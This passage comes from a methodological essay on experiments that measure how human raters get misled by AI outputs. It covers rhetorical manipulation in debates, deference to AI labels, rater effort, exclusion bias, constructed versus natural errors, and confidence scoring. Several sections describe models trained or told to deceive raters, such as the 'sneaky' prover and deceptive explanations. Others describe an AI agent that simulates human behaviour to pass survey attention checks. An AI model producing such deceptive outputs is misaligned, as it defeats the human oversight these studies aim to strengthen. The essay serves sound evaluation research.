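| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 points (−3.9 to 17.8) |
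| Fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points (−3.9 to 18.0) |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 raters saw each technique. The experiment also can't show which technique works best. Verbosity is a doubtful case of manipulation, because the longer version gave raters another relevant reason, which they could sensibly give some weight.

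Raters chose side A in 70.8% of the plain debates, slightly more often than when side A used a technique. The techniques therefore appeared to help side B but not side A. The plain condition had only 72 raters, too few to show whether the benefit was really one-sided. The main estimate does not depend on this group, because it compares debates where side A used the technique with debates where side B did.

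The experiment gives weaker evidence about speaking order, although Liu and colleagues report a large effect. Raters were right 63% of the time when the real culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. But the accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the first pair may have been easier. Story difficulty can't explain the effect of the techniques in the same way, because both sides used them in every story.

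In manipulated debates, 88 of the 297 raters correctly identified the more biased side after giving their verdict. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other raters. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But because the bias question came after the verdict, raters may instead have been more willing to call a side biased if they had already rejected it.

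### Trust in the source

A rater can also accept a wrong output because of who supposedly produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated this kind of trust in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which the experimenters attributed to either a human colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

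The suggested grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the fair grade was 2. A list told the teachers which answers were right, so they needed no special skill to work out the fair grade.

Teachers who saw the harsh grade gave grades an average of 1.38 points from the fair one when the label was "human" and 1.58 points when it was "AI". A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points away. After adjusting for teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% interval: 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. The unadjusted difference is about 14%.

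The label made no clear difference for the lenient grade. The average gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, but the interval for this comparison is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In a test that combined both versions, the effect of the label did depend on the direction of the error.

The student's work and the suggested grade were identical for both groups, so they can't explain the extra errors under the AI label. Goulas and colleagues call the effect "source-based deference". It is a systematic error, but the content of the output did not mislead the teachers. The experiment doesn't show how strongly the suggested 5 itself influenced them; measuring that would require a group with no suggested grade. The AI label might also have led teachers to check less, in which case some of the deference would be carelessness.

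The proposed explanation for the effect is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to a belief that the AI was competent. But the teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their own grade, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, even when the AI graded harshly.

Other experiments vary the stated source or people's expectations of it. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish physicians diagnostic information of fixed accuracy, labeled as either an AI prediction or the result of a common urine test. They recorded each physician's decisions before and after the information was given, to show how much it changed them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 online workers saw different introductory pages before using a chatbot, and their ratings reflected their expectations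 more than its performance.

Experimenters who want to study misleading content should therefore tell all raters the same thing about where the outputs came from. In the detective debates, AI models argued both sides, so raters' trust in AI could not give either side an advantage.

### Measuring effort

Comparison conditions show whether an output influenced a group, but an experimenter may also want to know which raters made an effort. Survey researchers have long worked on this problem. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) cites Meade and Craig's (2012) estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses show notable carelessness, and that far more people are careless for part of a survey. Meade and Craig used statements such as "I have never brushed my teeth", which attentive people should reject. A related check asks people to select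 a particular answer.

These checks catch people who don't read at all. They work less well in judging experiments, where a rater may read every instruction and still skim a long proof. Experimenters therefore need to measure how much effort raters put into judging the outputs themselves.

Time is the easiest measure to record. Bowling and colleagues describe a rule that flags people who spend less than two seconds per question on a page. They recommend timing each page, because someone who rushes through most of a survey but lingers on one part can have a normal total time. But a rater who spends a minute on a page may be reading or looking at a phone, and an expert may need only seconds to spot an error. Raters who read for a long time may also still be misled, since a persuasive argument may hold their attention.

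A log of checks is more specific, because it can show whether the rater opened the source, searched for a quotation or ran the program. It misses anything the rater checked mentally, and it doesn't show why the rater skipped a check. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A confident wrong answer may therefore cause the lack of checking that the experimenter records as carelessness.

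Comprehension questions test whether the rater took in the material, but passing an easy one is weak evidence of that. After the detective debates, Liu and colleagues asked what had happened in the story, and only two of 400 people failed. The right answer might be that a necklace had gone missing, which anyone who had read the opening would know. A harder question about the disputed evidence would reveal more, but it might also exclude people who tried hard and didn't understand.

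Written reasons show what raters believe persuaded them, but people are often unaware of what influenced them. Liu and colleagues coded 194 written explanations from manipulated debates for any sign that the rater had noticed a problem with how a side argued. In 162 (84%), the rater mentioned neither bias nor faulty reasoning. One rater called a side more persuasive because it pointed out that a suspect's baggy suit had large pockets, without noting that this side had also argued at greater length. Raters who based their verdict on physical evidence seem to have engaged with the case, but they still chose the manipulated side 31 of 45 times, so their explanations are not evidence that they resisted the rhetoric.

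Showing a rater the same items twice measures consistency. If a rater guesses by coin flip both times, the two verdicts will differ half the time, so the share of coin-flip judgments is about twice the share of reversals. A rater who reverses 10 of 100 verdicts has probably guessed on about 20 items. However, repeated items don't catch a rater who clicks "correct" every time or one who is fooled twice by the same invented quotation, because both give consistent verdicts. Raters may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide a guess.

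Bowling and colleagues recommend using several measures because each misses different kinds of carelessness. Ward and Meade likewise discuss several levels of screening in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (2023). Combining measures reduces the chance of missing a careless rater, but no combination can establish that a rater who tried hard was misled. The experimenter still needs a comparison condition to establish that.

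### Raters who ask an AI

All of these measures rely on raters doing the work themselves. A rater who pastes an output into a chatbot and copies its verdict may take a plausible amount of time, answer every comprehension question and submit a fluent explanation. The experiment then partly measures which outputs the chatbot accepts. If several raters use the same chatbot, they will tend to share its errors, which can look like the effect of a misleading output.

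Software can also pass standard attention checks. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to complete surveys, and it passed 99.8% of these checks in 6,000 trials. The agent simulated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors, so timing data would not reliably expose it either.

How often this happens in real studies is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a person who uses AI for help differs from an agent that someone sends through a survey link, and that both differ from an agent that maintains its own account on a recruitment platform. An agent with its own account would have to build up a credible history and get past the platform's other checks. Gordon, who co-wrote the reply, works for the recruitment platform Prolific, and Rothschild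 used to advise it. Their distinction is still sound, because passing a survey's checks is only one step in getting past a platform's.

Autonomous agents account for at most 1% of respondents on most platforms, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Human use of AI is harder to measure. Published estimates range from 0% to 35%, and they rely on different tasks, self-reports or detection tools that give conflicting results. The study observed AI use directly by linking the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their submissions on Prolific. It found that AI-assisted submissions were rare, but that researchers routinely approved them.

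Some newer checks stop AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents passed, though agents have improved since. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used a button that was invisible to people but detectable by software that controls a browser. Neither check would necessarily catch a person who consults a chatbot on another device. Experimenters can make a chatbot less useful by choosing tasks that require material it can't easily access, or by testing raters in person.

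### When exclusions distort the result

Experimenters often remove careless raters before analyzing the data. This is risky when the rule depends on the verdicts themselves, because misled raters and careless raters both accept many wrong outputs. Suppose that 100 people each judge ten wrong outputs:

| Raters | Number | Wrong outputs accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and seldom misled | 60 | 1 |
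| Careful but often misled | 25 | 8 |
| Careless | 15 | 9 |

The false-positive rate is 39.5%. Removing only the careless raters would lower it to 31%, the correct figure for careful people. A rule that drops anyone who accepts seven or more wrong outputs would also remove all 25 misled raters and lower the rate to 10%. The experimenter would then wrongly report that careful people are hard to fool.

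A better rule is to use separate items that no attentive rater could find convincing, such as an answer to a different question. Careless raters will often accept these, but raters who are misled only by persuasive arguments will reject them.

Exclusions can also unbalance groups that were alike at the start. Suppose 100 people read a plain wrong answer and another 100 read a dense version that has no effect on anyone's verdict. In each group, half are motivated and accept the answer 20% of the time, and half are unmotivated and accept it 60% of the time. Both groups therefore accept it 40% of the time. But the dense text bores half of its unmotivated readers so much that they fail a later attention check. Removing these 25 people leaves that group with 50 motivated and 25 unmotivated readers, who accept the answer 33% of the time, so the dense version wrongly appears to make people more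 careful.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 4* warns that such exclusions can bias even a randomized experiment when the treatment affects attention, and an unmeasured trait, such as motivation, affects both attention and the outcome. Selectively removing people after random assignment can undo the balance it created between the groups.

Attention checks can remove more cases from one condition than from another. *Moral echoes*, a study of how descriptions of morality affect responses to music, excluded 68 of 1,200 cases for failed attention checks. This was only 5.7% of the data, but 45 of the excluded cases came from the "immoral" condition and six from the "moral" one. Experimenters should therefore report exclusions for each condition.

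People who fail attention checks may also differ from those who pass. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people who failed with 919 who met all the inclusion criteria. The two groups' answers differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, impulsivity and self-control. Careless answering may have created some of these differences, since people who answer at random tend to score near the middle of a scale. If the differences are real, however, the sample left after excluding those who failed underrepresents people who may be easier to mislead.

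It is safest to screen raters before they see any output that differs between groups. If later exclusions are unavoidable, the experimenter can analyze the data with and without the excluded raters. *A randomized controlled trial of a video intervention*, which tested videos meant to encourage COVID-19 vaccination, did this after excluding people for short viewing times and failed attention checks. The main effect held in the full sample and changed only slightly.

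Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of the 400 raters in their experiment, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words per minute. They had not preregistered this speed limit. The rhetoric could have affected reading speed, so the rule might have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

The plan assigned 160 raters to debates in which side A used a technique and 160 to debates in which side B did. After exclusions, 148 and 149 remained. In the worst case, every excluded rater had chosen the side without the technique. If the experimenters followed the plan, 61.9% of raters would then have chosen side A when it used a technique and 53.1% when side B did. The shift would fall from 8.6 to 4.4 percentage points, still toward the side using the technique but small enough to be due to chance.

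## Does it matter how the wrong answers were made?

An experiment with reliable labels, careful raters and a good comparison condition can still misrepresent ordinary use because someone chose which wrong answers the raters would see. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, every manipulated debate had already swayed at least one AI rater. Their result therefore doesn't show how often the arguments in everyday AI answers sway people.

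### Four sources of wrong outputs

Experimenters can ask people to insert flaws, have a model write deceptive answers, pick out natural errors that have already fooled somebody, or take an unselected sample of the errors a model makes in normal use. In each case they can measure the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, but that share estimates something different:

| Source of the wrong outputs | What the acceptance rate estimates |
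|---|---|
| Flaws inserted by people | How often raters miss the kinds of flaw that these people thought of |
| A model told or trained to deceive | How often raters believe the errors this model writes under those instructions or rewards |
| Natural errors selected because they fooled someone | How often new raters accept errors that have already got past an earlier judge |
| An unselected sample of natural errors | How often raters accept the errors that this model makes on these tasks |

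Constructed and selected errors measure *vulnerability*, meaning how easily certain errors can fool raters. Only an unselected sample measures *prevalence*, meaning how often errors fool raters in practice. Prevalence also depends on how often the model is wrong:

wrong outputs accepted per output judged = P(wrong) × P(accepted given wrong).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Twenty of the wrong answers are convincing, and raters accept them 80% of the time. The other 80 contain obvious mistakes, and raters accept them 5% of the time. On average, raters accept 20 of the 100 wrong answers, 16 of them convincing and four with obvious mistakes. An experimenter then asks skilled people to write 100 wrong answers, all as convincing as the model's 20 convincing ones, and mixes them with 100 correct answers.

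| | P(wrong) | P(accepted given wrong) | Wrong outputs accepted per 100 judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural set | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Constructed set | 50% | 80% | 40 |

Both results are accurate. One is 20 times the other because the constructed set has five times the share of wrong answers, and raters accept those answers four times as often. The 40 greatly overstates the risk of using the model, but it would also be badly wrong to conclude from the 2 that raters are hard to fool.

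The two factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a better model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, ten of them convincing and ten plain. Raters accept 8.5 of the 20, or about 43%, compared with 20% before, but they accept fewer than one wrong answer per 100 judged, compared with two before. The percentage rises because the new model makes fewer of the errors that raters would have caught, even though no individual error has become more convincing.

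*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides figures for the formula. People answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They corrected 27.5% of its errors when they saw only its prediction, and 47.5% when they also saw its explanation, the best result for any kind of help. Uncorrected errors made up 0.40 × 0.725 = 29% of all answers without the explanation and 0.40 × 0.525 = 21% with it. Some of these people may have rejected the model's answer and chosen another wrong one. If a model were right 95% of the time and its errors were just as easy to correct, the 21% would fall to under 3%.

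### Flaws that people insert

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether raters could find planted flaws. Each question called for a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One person wrote an honest summary and another version with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, and a model wrote a third summary. Raters then listed as many faults as they could. Some of them also saw eight criticisms written by a model.

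If raters find more faults with a model's help, the model may be showing them real faults they would have missed, or persuading them of faults that don't exist. To tell which, Saunders and colleagues had the people who wrote the misleading summaries record the flaw they planted and check whether raters found it. Raters found it 27% of the time without help and 45% with help. The writers judged about the same share of the raters' criticisms to be valid in both conditions (73% and 71%), so the additional criticisms were mostly as sound as the others.

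Raters working alone missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws, even with no time limit. But the instructions told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, so some may never have reached the relevant passage. Their misses show that the flaws were hard to find, but don't show that anything in the summaries convinced them.

Unaided raters reported a fault in 54% of the model's own summaries, and aided raters in 78%. The 54% is the share of summaries in which unaided raters found anything to criticize, however minor, and nobody had established how many of those summaries were flawed. The 27% is the share of known flaws that raters found, so the two figures don't show that natural flaws are twice as easy to find.

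McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues later applied the approach to computer programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and tested it on an AI critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also collected natural bugs from cases where a rater had given ChatGPT's code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

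The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs were also unlike the errors models normally make. The natural bugs were ones that somebody had already caught. Neither set can therefore show how often people miss ChatGPT's own bugs.

The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer inserted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. If they are right, many of the misses came from a lack of effort or knowledge, so a high miss rate on inserted bugs is weak evidence that the code misled anyone.

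*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared constructed and natural errors directly by asking annotators to judge faulty programs, some written by students and some by a model imitating students. The annotators took 83.7% of the model's programs for human work. They also rated its errors as more plausible student mistakes than the real ones, with average scores of 4.27 and 3.78. The model mostly produced neat, textbook errors, such as a wrong condition or a loop that stops one step early, while the students' errors were messier and more varied. Constructed errors can therefore look natural one at a time and still be a poor sample of natural errors.

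### Models told or trained to deceive

People write flawed answers slowly, but a model can produce them in any quantity. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to do this with grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct. Training went in rounds:

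1. The experimenters trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They then trained the prover in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In its "sneaky" role, it earned them for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training material, and started the next round with fresh copies of both models.

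Sneaky solutions from early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones tended to contain a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that did not match the wording of the problem. People judging the sneaky solutions under time pressure were right less often about those from later rounds, although their accuracy remained fairly high.

The prover had learned to fool a small model, so the decline suggests that errors which fool a weak AI judge can also be harder for people to spot. But Kirchner and colleagues describe this test as a pilot study with design flaws, so the evidence is tentative. The test also can't show how often a model misleads people in normal use, since the prover made errors because it was rewarded for them.

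In another of their experiments, which had no deceptive role, they rewarded a prover only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than solutions the prover had written before this training. Training can therefore make outputs harder to judge even when it doesn't reward fooling anyone. But the fall in overall accuracy does not distinguish false positives from false negatives.

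In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) changed the prover-verifier game by giving the deceptive model the correct answer, because it would otherwise have to solve the problem to be sure of avoiding that answer. They did not test the results on people, but their change suggests a difference between deceptive and natural errors. A model that knows the answer can be told to argue against it on any question, including easy ones where raters will see through the argument. Natural errors are more likely on confusing questions, which may confuse the rater in the same way. Deceptive errors are therefore not always harder to detect than natural ones.

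AI-written arguments can be persuasive. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which deceptive AI-written explanations were more persuasive than accurate and honest ones. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe et al., 2025), models wrote arguments for and against possible answers to common-sense questions. On average, people rated an answer as more plausible after reading an argument for it and less plausible after reading one against it, even though everyone is an expert in common sense. Both experiments measure how vulnerable people are to such arguments when someone asks a model to write them.

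### Errors that someone has already judged

An experimenter who wants realistic errors may collect them from a model's normal work, but the way of collecting them can change the result as much as writing them from scratch. Take the 100 natural errors from the earlier example, 20 of them convincing and 80 plain. One person checks each answer, and the experimenter sorts the answers by that person's verdict before showing them to new raters:

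| Errors that the experimenter keeps | Convincing | Plain | New raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The 20 that the first person accepted | 16 | 4 | 65% |
| The 80 that the first person rejected | 4 | 76 | 9% |

The model, the errors and the raters' abilities are the same in every row. Keeping errors that have fooled someone more than triples the acceptance rate, and keeping only those that someone noticed cuts it by more than half.

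Liu and colleagues' screening resembles that in the second row, although they used AI raters and screened rewritten debates instead of natural errors. The contractors who tested their bugs on an AI critic applied a similar filter. Screening doesn't invalidate a comparison between conditions, but the size of the effect applies only to items that passed the screen. The experimenter also needs to leave the screening verdicts out of the result. In the second row, the first person accepted all 20 answers by definition, so including those verdicts would raise the acceptance rate further.

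Collecting only the errors that someone noticed, as in the third row, is the more serious problem for a study of misleading outputs. The first person accepted 16 of the 20 convincing errors, so those 16 never enter the collection. McAleese and colleagues' natural bugs have this limitation, as does any collection built from user complaints or corrected mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that the first rater had missed. They ran their AI critic on a large number of ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second person found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% applies only to flagged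 answers, and some of the criticisms may have persuaded people of faults that weren't real. Still, the records of noticed errors would have omitted all of these answers.

Selection can also work through task difficulty. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled a model repeatedly on hard programming problems until they had pairs of programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program and could not run either one. With enough sampling, the experimenters could find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. The model produced the errors naturally, but they were not a typical sample of its work, so the contractors' accuracy again measures vulnerability.

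An experimenter can select errors and still estimate prevalence by keeping track of what the selection left out. The overall acceptance rate is

share the first person accepted × rate among those + share the first person rejected × rate among those.

In the example, this gives 0.20 × 65% + 0.80 × 8.75% = 20%, the rate for the full set. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used the same logic to estimate how often AI models reach correct answers to science questions through illegitimate shortcuts. Experts examined 300 solutions and confirmed a shortcut in 35.2% of them. The sample was chosen to include many suspicious solutions, so the study did not use 35.2% as the rate for the whole collection. Instead, it estimated how often solutions flagged by an automatic auditor contained a shortcut and how often unflagged ones did, then weighted the two rates by the shares of flagged and unflagged solutions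 in the whole collection.

This correction requires the size of each group and some ratings from every group. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 students rated 40 mathematics answers, ten from each of four categories based on earlier labels. The equal numbers help in comparing categories, but a simple average over the 40 answers would not represent the model's normal output.

### How often the adviser is wrong

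The share of wrong outputs can also affect how much raters trust each output. Debate studies usually set this share at half. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison between debate and consultancy with AI models as the advisers. The stories came from the same collection as before, and the raters again could not read them.

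Human raters chose the right answer 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Most of the errors in consultancies occurred when advisers argued for the wrong answer. In related tests with AI raters, Khan and colleagues had advisers draft several arguments and kept the most persuasive one. This helped advisers on the wrong side more than those on the right side, so accuracy fell in consultancies. In debates, accuracy rose as advisers became more persuasive.

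The 78% depends directly on the decision to make half of the advisers wrong. Khan and colleagues found that a model with access to the story could answer 92.5% of the questions correctly, so an adviser that argued for the answer it had chosen itself would seldom be on the wrong side. Suppose that the 78% is an average of 90% with a right adviser and 66% with a wrong one. If the adviser were right 92.5% of the time and nothing else changed, raters would be right in

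0.925 × 90% + 0.075 × 66% = 88%

of consultancies, the same as in debates. They would do even better to follow the adviser every time. This is no objection to the experiment's purpose, which was to find out whether people can get the truth from an adviser they have no reason to trust. But the 10-point advantage of debate should not be taken as an estimate of what it would add to advice from a model that is usually right.

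In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had each participant judge eight AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, four right and four wrong. They chose an even split because, if nearly all the answers had been right, people who trusted every one would have scored well, and every kind of explanation would have seemed to work.

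Their main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This is different from the share of wrong answers that people accept, and it changes much more with the mix. When the AI's answer came with an explanation arguing that it was correct, people accepted 75% of the right answers and, according to the reported accuracy, about 58% of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, false trust is 58 / (58 + 75) = 44%. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and people accepted both kinds at the same rates, it would be

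(0.10 × 58) / (0.10 × 58 + 0.90 × 75) = 8%.

All of these calculations assume that people would judge each answer in the same way if fewer answers were wrong. They probably wouldn't, and they have a good reason not to. In the signal detection model, a rater who knows how often outputs are wrong makes the fewest errors overall with the threshold

c = ln[P(wrong) / P(correct)] / d′.

If half of the outputs are wrong, the best threshold is neutral. If few are wrong, an output that seems slightly doubtful is still more likely to be right than wrong, so it makes sense to accept it. For a rater with a d′ of 1.5, the result is:

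| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best c | Accepts, of wrong outputs | Accepts, of correct outputs | Wrong outputs accepted per 100 judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 23% | 77% | 11 |
| 10% | −1.46 | 76% | 99% | 8 |

The rater's skill and the outputs' persuasiveness are the same in both rows, but a sensible rater is more than three times as likely to accept a wrong output when wrong outputs are rare. An experiment in which half the outputs are wrong may therefore overstate the total number of wrong outputs people accept and understate how likely people are to accept any given one.

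People can adjust in this way only if they know or learn how reliable the adviser is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much participants still trusted it.

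In experiments where participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, advisers that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and advisers that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the adviser that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, a difference that was not statistically reliable. People evidently could not tell from the conversations alone that an adviser was always wrong.

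The first of these experiments, which gave feedback to 123 students, also compared an adviser that was always right with one that was right half the time. On the fifth question, the adviser with the perfect record moved participants' confidence 14 points further toward its answer, but it was less clear whether it persuaded more of them to choose that answer. Advisers with a perfect record were persuasive even when they argued for a false answer there, so a good record can make a rare error more dangerous.

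A 50% error rate should therefore matter most when raters receive feedback or know about the design. Khan and colleagues gave their raters no feedback after initial training, but the raters may already have learned to expect unreliable advisers. To study an adviser that is usually right, it is better to use one, as Recchia and colleagues did with GPT-4, which answered three-quarters of their questions correctly. If that yields too few errors, the experimenter can vary the share of wrong outputs between groups and test whether this changes how often raters accept the same wrong outputs.

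### The case for constructed errors

Only an unselected sample measures prevalence, but constructed errors avoid several of its practical drawbacks. One advantage is that the flaw is known. McAleese and colleagues found that people agreed more often about which of two criticisms was better when they could refer to a description of an inserted bug.

Constructed errors also make experiments more precise. Suppose raters accept 30% of a model's wrong answers and the model is wrong 5% of the time. In a natural sample of 200 answers, only about ten are wrong. With one judgment per answer, the standard error of the acceptance rate is about 14 percentage points, too large to support almost any conclusion. If the experimenter makes half of the 200 answers wrong, the standard error falls to under 5 points. To find 100 natural errors, the experimenter would need to label about 2,000 answers.

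Sometimes natural errors aren't available. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, wanted to study programs that contain both human and AI mistakes. Naturally occurring AI mistakes would have been more realistic, but records seldom show which parts of a program a model wrote, and companies restrict access to their code. So the researchers had two models insert bugs into existing programs, which produced 8,808 faulty versions. Automatic checks confirmed that the programs were syntactically valid, but not that each inserted bug was realistic.

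Finally, experimenters can use constructed errors to test how raters might handle mistakes from systems that don't exist yet. Saunders and colleagues found that the share of outputs in which raters could find no fault rose from under 15% for their weakest models to over 30% for their strongest. As models improve and stop making obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors may be hard to spot. An experimenter who waits for a natural sample of such errors will learn how raters handle them only after people have begun to rely on the model.

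Good performance on a stress test is reassuring only if the constructed errors cover the kinds that models will make. McAleese and colleagues trained their AI critic largely on inserted bugs, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Compared with ordinary ChatGPT, it performed better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. Human raters who practice on constructed errors could learn to overlook the same types of error.

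## How can confidence separate misled from careless raters?

An acceptance rate doesn't distinguish guesses from firm beliefs, so many experimenters also ask raters how sure they are. Raters who know they are guessing should report a confidence near 50%, while raters who believed an invented quotation should report 80% or 90% and be wrong. Confident errors therefore seem to point to misleading outputs, and unconfident ones to guessing.

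Confidence does not always separate misled raters from careless ones. Some careless raters click the end of the scale every time because it is quick, so they report complete confidence in outputs they never read. Other raters were sure of the wrong answer before they saw the output. Someone who believes the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents will accept that answer confidently from any source. An output can also mislead people without making them sure. If an argument raises a rater's belief in a wrong answer from 20% to 55%, the rater accepts the answer because of the argument, but a confidence of 55% looks like a guess.

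The experimenter can separate most of these cases by asking for confidence before and after raters see the output, and by plotting it separately for correct and wrong outputs. In this invented example, each figure is the probability that a rater gives to the answer the output supports:

| Rater | Wrong answer, before | Wrong answer, after | Correct answer, before | Correct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
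| Guesses knowingly | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clicks the top of the scale | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Already believed the wrong answer | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Misled by the output | 40% | 85% | 60% | 85% |

If the experimenter had asked only once, after the wrong output, the last three raters would all have looked confidently wrong. Pooling correct and wrong outputs would hide even more, because an average confidence of 70% can come from raters who say 70% for every output or from raters who say 95% for correct outputs and 45% for wrong ones.

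We need a control group to separate misled raters from those who trust whatever an AI system answers, because both groups would move from 40% to 85% in the table.

### Scoring confidence

On a full-range scale, raters state the probability, from 0% to 100%, that an output is correct. On a half-range scale, they first give a verdict and then state, from 50% to 100%, how likely that verdict is to be right. A rater who gives an output a 10% chance of being correct on the full-range scale would reject it with 90% confidence on the half-range scale.

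The usual score for such reports is the Brier score. If r is the reported probability that an output is correct, and y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = average of (r − y)².

Lower is better. Accepting a wrong output with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and accepting it with 60% confidence costs 0.36.

The score combines two separate abilities. To pull them apart, the experimenter groups together all reports of the same probability. Let w be a group's share of all reports, r the probability reported in it, o the share of its outputs that are correct, and ō the share of all outputs that are correct. Then

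Brier score = calibration error − resolution + ō(1 − ō)

calibration error = Σ w(r − o)²

resolution = Σ w(o − ō)².

Calibration error is low when raters' probabilities match how often the outputs are correct, so that about 80% of the outputs they rate at 80% are correct. Resolution is high when raters give different probabilities to correct and wrong outputs. The last term depends only on the mix of outputs. *Expected calibration error*, another common measure, averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, Σ w|r − o|, and does not measure resolution.

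Here are the scores of three raters who judge the same 100 outputs, half of them correct:

| Rater | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Says 100% every time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Says 90% for 60 outputs (42 of them correct) and 10% for the other 40 (8 correct) | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.218 | 0.16 |

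The rater who says 50% every time has perfect calibration but provides no information. Only the third rater distinguishes between outputs, and this rater has the best Brier score despite a worse expected calibration error than the guesser. Two-thirds of the third rater's Brier penalty comes from the 18 wrong outputs rated at 90%. Those outputs are worth examining for misleading content, but the score can't show why the rater believed them.

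*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) gives an extreme example of the difference between the two abilities. Someone who is right 60% of the time reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 89% in every wrong one. This person's confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but is almost 30 percentage points too high on average.

### Paying for honest reports

These scores are meaningful only if raters report what they believe, and a badly designed bonus can reward exaggeration. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which raters expect to earn the most by reporting their true belief.

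The Brier score is one. Suppose the experimenter deducts (r − y)² dollars from a bonus, and a rater believes that an output has a probability b of being correct. The rater's expected loss is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is smallest when r equals b. A rater who is 60% sure expects to lose 24 cents by reporting 60% and 40 cents by reporting 100%.

If the experimenter deducts the plain distance |r − y| instead, the same rater expects to lose 48 cents by reporting 60% but only 40 cents by reporting 100%. This rule pays anyone who leans slightly toward an answer to claim certainty, so the results would contain many confident errors by people who had serious doubts. A bonus for being certain and right has the same effect if there is no penalty for being certain and wrong.

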